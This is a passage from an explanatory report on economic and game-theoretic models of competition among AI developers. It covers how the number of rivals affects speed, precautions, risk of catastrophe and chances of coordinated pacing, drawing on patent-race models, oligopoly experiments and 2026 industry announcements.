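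Only players without a good signal leave, so an exit makes the others more pessimistic and can set off a wave of further exits. The wave ends when everyone without a good signal has left, or when a moment passes with no exits and the remaining players regain confidence. Even with a very large number of players, the timing and size of the waves remain random.

In a technology race, one well-informed developer's exit might set off a similar wave of exits and end the race without any agreement. But the chance to learn from others also gives each player a reason to wait. Murto and Välimäki find that players stay in the game longer than they would if they couldn't learn from each other. This helps when conditions are good, because fewer players leave by mistake, but when conditions are bad, players find out too late. In *Experimentation and Observational Learning in a Market with Exit*, a related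 model of firms, they also find that firms tend to stay too long in a bad market.

In Murto and Välimäki's model, players affect one another only through what their actions reveal, so a player that stays too long harms only itself. Staying too long would do more damage in a technology race, because a developer that waits for more evidence before stopping can cause a disaster that ends everyone's gains.

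A larger field can also weaken the warning from a single exit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next step is dangerous. Each developer runs its own test, which raises an alarm 60% of the time if the step is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. Developers stop if and only if their own test raises an alarm. A developer that sees only its rivals' decisions would revise its estimate as follows:

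| What the developer sees | Estimated chance that the step is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Its only rival stops | 60% |
| One of four rivals stops, three continue | 12% |
| Two of four rivals stop, two continue | 64% |
| All four rivals stop | 99.7% |

If the step is dangerous, at least one of four rivals will stop 97% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rival. Warnings are therefore more common in a larger field, but a lone warning is less convincing when the other developers continue. When nearly everyone else has stopped, the evidence of danger is so strong that a developer would continue only if it ignored the evidence or wanted to continue anyway.

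Noticing a stop late also weakens this kind of learning. A rival that has stopped unnoticed looks like one whose tests were clean, so the other developers may feel reassured when they should be alarmed. A stop is also weaker evidence of danger if developers sometimes leave for unrelated reasons, such as running out of money. If 30% of developers whose tests raised no alarm would leave anyway, a developer that saw its only rival stop would raise its estimated chance of danger from 20% to 33%, instead of to 60%.

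## Do more rivals make each developer faster or less careful?

Most models predict that more rivals make each developer faster or less careful, but some predict the opposite when rivals are added to a race that already has two developers. The result depends heavily on how much of the danger a developer attributes to its own choices. In the models below, a developer chooses its speed or how many precautions to take, whereas in the models discussed so far it usually advanced at a fixed speed and chose only when to stop. Most of the races below end only when someone reaches a set goal.

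### Why patent races give two answers

Economists first studied the effect of extra rivals in patent races, where several firms pursue the same discovery and only the first to make it earns the reward. Spending more raises a firm's rate of discovery, but luck also affects who gets there first. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, while *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) found that each invests more.

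The two models differ in when firms pay. Loury's firms pay the whole cost at the start, as if they were building a laboratory. Lee and Wilde's firms pay running costs until someone makes the discovery. Let V be the reward, x a firm's spending, h its rate of discovery, a the combined rate of its rivals and r the discount rate. Leaving out any fixed cost of entry, a firm's expected profit is

Loury: Vh/(a + h + r) − x

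Lee and Wilde: (Vh − x)/(a + h + r)

Adding rivals raises *a*. In Loury's model, extra spending then improves a firm's chances less, but the firm still pays the full amount. In Lee and Wilde's model, a rival's success also ends the firm's spending. With more rivals, the firm expects to pay for higher speed over a shorter time, which lowers the expected cost of that speed.

To see the difference, suppose a firm's rate of discovery is the square root of its spending, the reward is 1 and there is no discounting.

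| Number of firms | Loury: each firm's total spending | Lee and Wilde: each firm's spending per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% of the reward | 11% of the reward |
| 3 | 11.1% | 16% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 20% |

In both models, the discovery comes sooner when there are more firms. Each firm in Loury's model does less research as rivals are added, but the additional firms more than make up for this, and the average wait falls from 1.4 units of time with two firms to 0.7 with five. If every unit of research carried some danger, the total danger could therefore rise even though each firm did less.

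### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a disaster to this kind of race. In its game, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

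A developer values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves, and all choose the same safety level. If one developer lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, three things matter:

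- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e.
- If it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, a disaster becomes more likely by ε.

The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each developer chooses

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this is above 1. The number of developers affects only the loss. A developer in a large field is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Enmity and the number of developers appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect.

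Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for developers that know only their own capability and for developers that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| Importance of capability | What developers know | Two developers | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (μ = 1) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| | Their own | 56% | 63% | 72% |
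| | Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| High (μ = 5) | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Their own | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| | Everyone's | 9.7% | 14% | 22% |

When capability matters little, cutting precautions is an effective way to win, and extra developers make the race more dangerous whatever they know. Extra developers also add danger when capability matters a lot and is public, because they narrow the strongest developer's lead. That developer always wins, and it takes full precautions if its lead over the runner-up is at least e. With μ = 5, the lead averages 1.7 with two developers and 0.8 with five.

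The effect reverses when capability matters a lot and each developer knows only its own capability. A developer with one rival then cuts precautions only if its capability is below 1.5, while a developer with four rivals does so below 3. But the most capable developer wins, and the most capable of five rarely has low capability. The chance that the winner is below the cutoff is 9% with two developers and 8% with five. When the winner is below the cutoff, it tends to be closer to it with five developers than with two, and so more careful. At this level of enmity, five developers are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8.

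Higher enmity makes every race in the game more dangerous. With two developers and μ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 0% to 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 42% to 67% if everyone knows everyone's capability.

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on μ and e, as the table shows. A preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds luck, so that a slightly higher score no longer guarantees victory. When luck matters enough, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because developers that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those that discover they are close.

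In Emery and colleagues' model, the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be the weaker developers, which cut more corners, and each developer relies on the other to be careful. The model has only two developers, so it doesn't show how adding a third would affect the risk. But it suggests that the safest results in the table for five developers are fragile, because they depend on the assumption that the four losers are harmless.

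### How much risk a month's delay must remove

In Gan's model, each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses how fast to advance by setting a constant share for research during a "takeoff" period. This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Slower research delays the end of takeoff but gives safety research more time to reduce the hazard. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes.

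Each developer has a business worth B and also competes for a prize Π, which goes to the commercial leader. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how strongly the market rewards being early. The developer's payoff is

e^(−industry hazard) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where T is its arrival date and p its chance of winning the prize.

Suppose one of N identical developers considers arriving a month earlier. If all of them did so, the industry hazard would rise by V. This developer's own research accounts for only one Nth of that, so if it alone arrived earlier, the hazard would rise by V/N.

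The developer gains r from receiving its payoff a month sooner, and its chance of winning the prize rises by κp(1 − p). When p = 1/N, this better chance raises its payoff by the proportion κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives Gan's hurdle:

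V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The hurdle is the sum of r, for ordinary impatience; (N − 1)r, because the developer ignores most of the danger; and κ(N − 1)π, from the contest. The last two terms grow with the number of developers, N. With N = 1, only r remains, which is also the hurdle Gan derives for a common rule.

For his main example, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B. The hurdle and its parts are in percent a month:

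| Developers | Impatience | Ignored danger | Contest | Hurdle | Share of compute on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or a common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

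The first rival makes by far the largest difference, as it did in the contest for customers. A fifth developer changes nothing, because when there are four, each already spends everything on research except the 5% for safety. Research shares rise much more steeply than danger because extra research saves little time. Compute grows so fast that a developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% arrives only four months later.

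The contest accounts for most of the hurdle, but its effect is so large partly because developers ignore most of the danger. If three developers ignored the danger to others but had no contest to win, they would spend 0.33% of their compute on research, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. If they competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research, they would spend 3.1%, with a 33% chance. If they competed and also ignored the danger to others, they would spend 50%, with a 75% chance.

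These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50% research share, and chose κ so that three developers would behave that way. The row for three developers is therefore an input, and only the other rows are the model's predictions.

The predictions also depend on how much a head start is worth. If κ were half as large, three developers would spend 8% on research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two developers face in the main example. If κ were twice as large, three developers would behave like four. Nobody has measured κ for AI, so the model can't show whether a real industry of three is closer to the table's row for two developers or for four.

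Slowing down is worthwhile in this model only because safety research makes later progress less dangerous. Without such research, delay would just leave everyone exposed for longer, and neither rivals nor a common rule would slow the race.

### When each newcomer brings its own danger

The table uses Gan's fixed industry total, so a larger field gives each developer a smaller part of the danger. In his version with a fixed amount per developer (a third of the total for three), a newcomer doesn't reduce the part that a developer counts as its own, and the hurdle becomes

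V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

With the same values, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It peaks at three because an extra rival affects it in two opposite ways. The rival raises the hurdle by leaving each developer with more of the prize still to win (the factor 1 − 1/N). But it also lowers the hurdle by reducing each developer's chance of winning, so the business that developer already owns makes up more of what it could lose in a disaster.

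If developers had no such business (B = 0), the hurdle would keep rising with every added rival. The contest for customers fits this case, because all of a developer's profit there depends on its market share. The proportional gain in that contest was β + γ(1 − 1/n), which contains the same factor, 1 − 1/n, and never falls as rivals are added.

Gan reports that total risk rises with each additional developer from one to five. Interpolating between his published values gives a rough idea of the size:

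| Developers | Share of compute on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | about 34% | about 55% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four | about 44% | about 83% |
| Five | about 34% | about 87% |

Developers face the same hurdle whether there are two or five of them, so they choose the same speed, but five create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. To keep total danger constant, each of the five would have to cut its hazard by 60%. In Gan's calibrated cases, as in Loury's patent race, each developer does less but the total still rises. Gan did not prove that this always holds.

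### Racing for a prize with negative value

Developers can also keep racing when they expect winning to leave them worse off. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom". In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

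In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom costs every firm 300. If the winner's AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, winning is worth 80 − 60 = 20. If competition has lowered that chance to 70%, winning is worth 70 − 90 = −20. The firm still prefers to win, because losing to a rival whose AGI is also 70% safe is worth −90. Winning has positive value only when the chance of safety is above 75%. The critical market size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the chance of safety below 75%.

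Dziuda gave the same reason to UChicago Harris (2026), saying that doom affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well "hope to be the one that wins". A single firm in the example would not build AGI at 70%, because not building gives it zero instead of −20. This also requires the loss from doom to be larger than the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster only reduces profits to zero, so the technology can't have a negative value to the developers, however dangerous it is.

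Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. Below that size, they make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but raise it in an industry with two or three firms.

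Dividing the industry's existing resources among more firms gives each one fewer resources and more rivals. Below the critical size, both changes make AGI more dangerous. Above it, having fewer resources would make each firm safer, but the pressure from additional rivals outweighs this. More firms therefore increase the danger on either side of the critical size. In Gan's main version, they also do so at every size until research reaches its upper limit.

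Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI and concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter them at all. Suppose AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs 10 and is safe with probability 90%, and a catastrophe costs each rival 500. Deploying is worth 0.9V − 50 − 10, and letting the other deploy is worth −50. The expected loss of 50 appears on both sides and cancels out, so a developer deploys once V reaches about 11. With no rival, it would wait until V reached 67. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 1,000 would increase the threshold without a rival to 122 but leave the threshold with a rival at 11. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" and argues that the loss also cancels out with more than two developers. If so, the first rival removes the deterrent, and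 further rivals change little. If a developer thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's, the losses no longer cancel out, and the difference gives it a reason to deploy even earlier. For example, if the rival's AGI would be safe with a probability of only 80%, letting the rival deploy would carry an expected loss of 100, compared with 50 from deploying first.

### Why two developers can be worse than five

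Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two is the most dangerous number of developers. In the model, each developer chooses how powerful to make its technology, and disaster strikes if the most powerful one exceeds a hidden threshold. If there is no disaster, each developer's chance of winning a prize depends on how powerful its technology is compared with the others'. A developer that is more cautious than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore choose the same level of power, which is set by the developer that values winning most.

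Polborn's example sets the prize at a tenth of what a developer would lose in a disaster. When a lead is moderately useful (a contest parameter α of 3), the formula gives a 6.7% chance of disaster with two developers, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. When even a small lead is nearly decisive (α = 30), the chances are 42%, 39% and 32%. A single developer would take no risk because it has no rival to beat.

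Additional rivals help here because a small increase in a developer's power is less likely to decide the contest when it has many rivals. The developer's gain from that increase is proportional to (N − 1)/N², the same factor that determines each firm's spending in Loury's patent race without discounting. The danger to the developer stays the same, because a disaster is just as bad for it however many others are harmed.

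These figures describe the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible, because one developer's restraint achieves nothing when all the others are that reckless.

Polborn's proof also requires that the prize be worth no more than the loss from disaster. If the prize were ten times that loss and α were 3, the chance of disaster would rise from 56% with two developers to 62% with four, and then fall with more. Polborn considers such a large prize unrealistic when the disaster is death, but it is more plausible for a company that counts only its own losses.

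A newcomer that cares more about winning also reverses the result. In the example with a 6.7% chance of disaster, adding a third developer like the first two would lower the chance to 6.1%. If the third valued winning five times as much as they did, the chance would rise to 22%, because the other two would match its recklessness. A larger field is more likely to include such a developer, just as it is more likely to include one that refuses to stop. Polborn's case for more developers therefore depends on newcomers being no more reckless than existing ones.

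### Why the models disagree

The models' results differ mostly because each model attributes a different share of the danger to a single developer's choices. In Polborn's model, a developer that moves ahead of the others creates all of the extra danger. In Gan's main version, it creates only 1/N of the extra danger that would result if all N developers made the same move. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's carelessness adds to the danger only if that developer wins.

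Changing this assumption alone changes the answer in Polborn's model. The next table keeps his prize at a tenth of the loss from disaster and makes winning chances proportional to power (α = 1). The last two columns are extensions.

| Chance of disaster | The most reckless developer determines the danger | A fixed total, divided equally | Each developer adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 2.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
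| Three | 2.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Five | 1.5% | 7.3% | 7.5% |

When developers divide a fixed total danger, each one becomes more reckless as the field grows because it is responsible for less of that danger. When each developer adds its own danger, each is exactly as careful as in Polborn's model. The risk from each falls from 2.3% with two developers to 1.5% with five, but the total risk rises because there are more developers. The extra care makes the whole race safer only when the danger comes solely from the frontier.

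When a developer becomes more careful after new rivals enter, the race as a whole could be safer or more dangerous. Which one depends on how the hazards combine, and evidence from AI incidents suggests a mixture of shared and separate causes.

The value of a small lead can affect the risk of disaster more than the number of developers does. In Polborn's example, raising α, which represents that value, from 3 to 30 increases the chance of disaster with two developers from 6.7% to 42%. Going from two to five developers at α = 3 lowers the chance by about two percentage points. Emery and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them.

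Rivalry also affects different choices in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Gan fixes the goal, so rivalry can only make developers reach it sooner and with less safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh's baseline fixes the speed, so rivalry can only make developers go further. Real developers could do both, in which case either model alone would understate the effect of rivalry.

Most of these models also don't let developers respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh describe Armstrong and colleagues' game as a static race, in which questions of what developers can observe and how they coordinate over time don't arise. In Tan's model, the catastrophe cancels out because the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. If the rival would see the developer hold back and do the same, holding back would be worth zero instead of −50. In the example, both developers would then wait until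 AGI was worth at least 67, and a larger catastrophe would make them wait longer.

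## Is it easier for fewer developers to slow down together?

Two developers can probably slow down together more easily than four or five. In market experiments, pairs of firms sometimes learn to hold back, while groups of four almost never do. In Gan's model, when one developer holds back, a single rival loses its reason to race for the prize, but in a larger group the remaining rivals can race harder. Reducing the number of developers also has drawbacks, and it doesn't remove rivals abroad.

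### Pausing until safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two developers who can pause, slow down and resume whenever they like. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety, which stands for alignment research and society's preparedness, improves at a constant speed g that is slower than the developers' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the frontier is ahead of safety, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens.

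Profits work as they did in the example where news of a stop arrived slowly. A developer's profit rises at the proportional rate α with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's progress.

Fudenberg and Koh study two strategies, racing and pacing. Racing means advancing at full speed whatever happens. Pacing depends on where the developers are relative to each other and to safety. If they are level with each other and with safety, they advance at the speed of safety and never face danger. If they are slightly ahead of safety, they pause until it catches up. A developer behind its rival advances at full speed, and the leader decides whether to wait.

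A developer gives up less profit growth by slowing down if its rival slows down too. If both drop from full speed to the speed of safety, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β). A developer that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress keeps hurting its sales. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make an endless race as valuable as it is under the actual hazard.

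In one of their examples, safety advances at half the top speed, α is 2, β is 1 and the discount rate is 3. Slowing down then costs 0.5 if both developers do it and 1 if only one does. The table gives the value of each developer's business, as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time, when both start level with safety.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
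| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the danger is too small to justify slowing down, even if both developers do it. At 1.5, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. At 0.9, both developers prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. For example, if a leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival, its business is worth 0.345 if it races from the start. If it slows down until the rival catches up and both then race, its business is worth 0.340. If both pace after the rival catches up, the same formulas give 0.370.

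Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead, which a developer far in front won't do. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, the leader waits only if it earns less than about 2.4 times as much as its rival.

Developers can also wait too long to pause. At the same constant hazard, two equally advanced developers that have moved ahead of safety pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it will take longer, they race on, because pausing would expose them to too much danger while they earned no extra profit. A frontier far ahead of safety can therefore make developers unwilling to pause, since existing technology stays dangerous until safety catches up. In the earlier case, where stopping ended all danger, a more advanced frontier usually made them more willing to stop.

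Developers lose less by slowing down when safety progresses faster. With safety advancing at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the loss would be 0.2 if both developers slowed down together and 0.4 if only one did. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress and a higher hazard both make pacing easier to sustain, and that greater patience never makes it harder.

### When developers can hide their progress

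So far, each developer has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that work on models internally for a fixed time before releasing them. A rival sees a model only when it is released, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create danger.

Developers can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either of them breaks it. But a long delay before release lets a developer that cheats build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing works only if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time, a little over half the time an endless race would last on average. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest workable delay is 0.09 units. Above a hazard of 1, pacing is an equilibrium at any delay, because a developer wouldn't benefit from racing ahead even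 if nobody noticed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to allowing this, and OpenAI said it would do the same, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The evaluations would help sustain pacing only if rivals learned the results.

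### What an extra developer changes

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has two developers, so it doesn't show whether a third would make pacing harder, but its profit formula can be extended to three. Suppose the third developer's progress also lowers each rival's profit at a rate of 1. The profit each developer gives up in a joint slowdown then falls from 0.5 to zero, because none of the three earns more when all advance together. A developer that slows down alone still gives up 1. All three would therefore prefer joint pacing at any hazard, but at hazards up to 1, each would still have reason to race if its rivals were racing. So a larger group can gain more from slowing down together, even though doing so is no easier.

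The usual explanation for lasting restraint is a repeated game, in which developers hold back because cheating would later end everyone's restraint. Suppose several developers have paused at the same level and share a market equally. One of them secretly advances by one level and earns more for one period. When the others notice, the pause collapses, and everyone's profit, adjusted for the danger, falls to half of what it was during the pause.

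Let G be the cheat's profit during that first period, as a multiple of its profit under the pause, and let δ be the weight it gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth G + 0.5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is therefore better if

δ ≥ (G − 1)/(G − 0.5)

In the contest for customers with γ = 1, and leaving out any growth in the prize, this gives:

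| Developers | Extra profit from a secret lead | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 46% | 48% |
| Three | 73% | 59% |
| Five | 102% | 67% |

Cheating is more tempting in a larger group because each developer starts with a smaller share and has more customers to win. But even five developers can keep the agreement if they notice cheating quickly. An ordinary business values profit a month from now at about 99% of the same profit today, so punishment that comes a month later still counts. The number of developers matters much more when cheating takes years to discover, or when developers expect the race to end too soon for later punishment to matter much.

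False alarms also become more common in a larger group. If each developer has a 5% chance a year of wrongly appearing to cheat, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is 10% with two developers, 14% with three and 23% with five. A group that resumes racing after any alarm would break up more often as it grew. It could respond less harshly, but that would do less to deter real cheating.

### Why two are few and four are many

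In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested how the number of firms affects restraint. Participants acted as firms in markets of two, three, four or five and repeatedly chose how much to produce. Each firm could sell more by producing more, but higher total output lowered the price for everyone, so all the firms would have earned more if they had all produced less.

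Standard theory gives benchmarks for output in such a market when costs are constant and the demand curve is a straight line. If a perfectly competitive market would produce 100, firms acting as one would produce 50. If each firm instead does what is best for itself given the others' output, the total is 67 with two firms, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five.

Some pairs of firms kept their output below the two-firm benchmark. Three-firm markets tended to produce about as much as theory predicts for self-interested firms. Markets with four or five firms never showed lasting restraint. They usually produced at least the predicted amount, and some of them came close to the output of a perfectly competitive market.

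Later experiments mostly agree. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several in which participants couldn't communicate. In one, participants restrained output more when the number of firms fell from six to four, and more again when it fell from four to two. Another found more collusion with two firms than with three, although the difference wasn't significant when managers took part.

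Longer experience helps pairs but not larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms eventually learned to restrain output, but no market with four firms did so permanently. Average output in four-firm markets always stayed above the level theory predicts for self-interested firms.

Holding back output is similar to slowing down in a race, because each participant gives up something for a benefit they all share. But these markets had no disaster to avoid, and in many of the experiments participants couldn't talk to each other. AI developers publicly discuss slowing down, and a serious danger gives each of them its own reason to be cautious. Four developers might therefore manage better than four firms in a laboratory. But their task would be harder in one respect, because research is much easier to hide than goods for sale.

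### What one developer can achieve alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development across the industry. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Gan estimates what a developer would achieve by slowing down alone.

In his main example, three developers each spend 50% of their compute on research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its research to 0.06%, the share that would be best for all three under a common rule, the other two cut theirs only to 35%.

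| One developer's research share | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three had to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, one developer's restraint achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Even that may overstate the effect of acting alone, because Gan's main version attributes a third of the danger to each developer, so one that nearly stops removes most of its third whatever the others do. If the danger came only from the most advanced developer, only the rivals' response would matter. Assuming they still cut research to 35%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 71%.

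How rivals respond depends on how many there are. In Gan's model, a month's head start raises a developer's expected payoff by the proportion

κΠp(1 − p)/(Πp + B)

where p is its chance of winning the prize Π, B is the value of the business it keeps either way, and κ measures how much the market rewards being early. When one developer slows down, p rises for each of the others, with two opposite effects. A rival that already expects to win more has relatively less to gain from a head start. But with three or more developers, each rival also moves closer to even odds, where a head start changes its chances most.

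Gan finds that a small amount of restraint by one developer makes its rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with the businesses developers already have. The ratio of the two, Π/B, must be above N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. Below that threshold, rivals speed up. The threshold is 0 for two developers, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 for three developers, 8 for four and 15 for five.

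The formula can also show what happens if one developer gives up the prize entirely. The next table uses Gan's values for the prize (three times B) and κ (0.075 a month).

| Developers at the start | Gain from a month's head start | Rivals' gain after one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.25% | 0% |
| Three | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Four | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Five | 2.25% | 2.4% |

With two developers, one can end the contest by withdrawing. With three, one developer's withdrawal only slightly weakens the others' incentive to race. With four or five, a withdrawal gives the remaining developers slightly more reason to race, although in Gan's main example they already spend as much on research as they can.

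Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, their model predicts that when one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan's result suggests that rivals are more likely to respond this way when there are few competitors or the prize is very large.

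### Anthropic's six-week delay

In one real case, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

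In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses, estimates a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because other research continues while pretraining is paused.

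Even if the delay did set Anthropic back a full six weeks, the loss would be tolerable in Gan's model. The chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31% for a developer that had been level with two rivals. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether a company could tolerate slowing down for a year.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that waiting this long throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't an independent check on Lifland's estimates. In their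 analysis, waiting achieves little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

OpenAI published its own post on the same day. According to *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in the post for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and mentioned that OpenAI had paused training earlier in the year. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), which covers the post, mentions no delay to match Anthropic's. A few days is too short to judge how rivals will respond, but so far OpenAI has promised to match Anthropic's outside evaluators, which need not slow it down, and has announced no matching delay.

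In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects companies to influence each other mainly by example, in a "Race to the Top" where rivals copy responsible practices because these help to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence too. If recruits and customers reward caution strongly enough, a cautious developer loses less than it would in the models. But rivals may most readily copy the practices that don't slow them down.

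Rivals also cannot rely much on temporary slowdowns. After earlier slowdowns in 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In the repeated game, restraint lasts because each developer can predict what the others will do and check that they have done it.

### Publishing findings and auditing safety

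Developers could also slow down without agreeing on a speed. Gan considers a case where every developer immediately publishes all its findings about AI capabilities. No developer could then get ahead, so research would not increase any developer's share of the prize. Each developer's research would also advance the technology for everyone, so the developer would have to weigh the full danger of that advance against its own gain from reaching the goal sooner. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and developers would choose the same pace as under a common rule.

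With three developers, average research falls from 50% of compute to 0.06%. Removing only the contest for the prize would leave it at 0.33%. Under full publication, the number of developers no longer affects the pace, so five would slow down as much as two.

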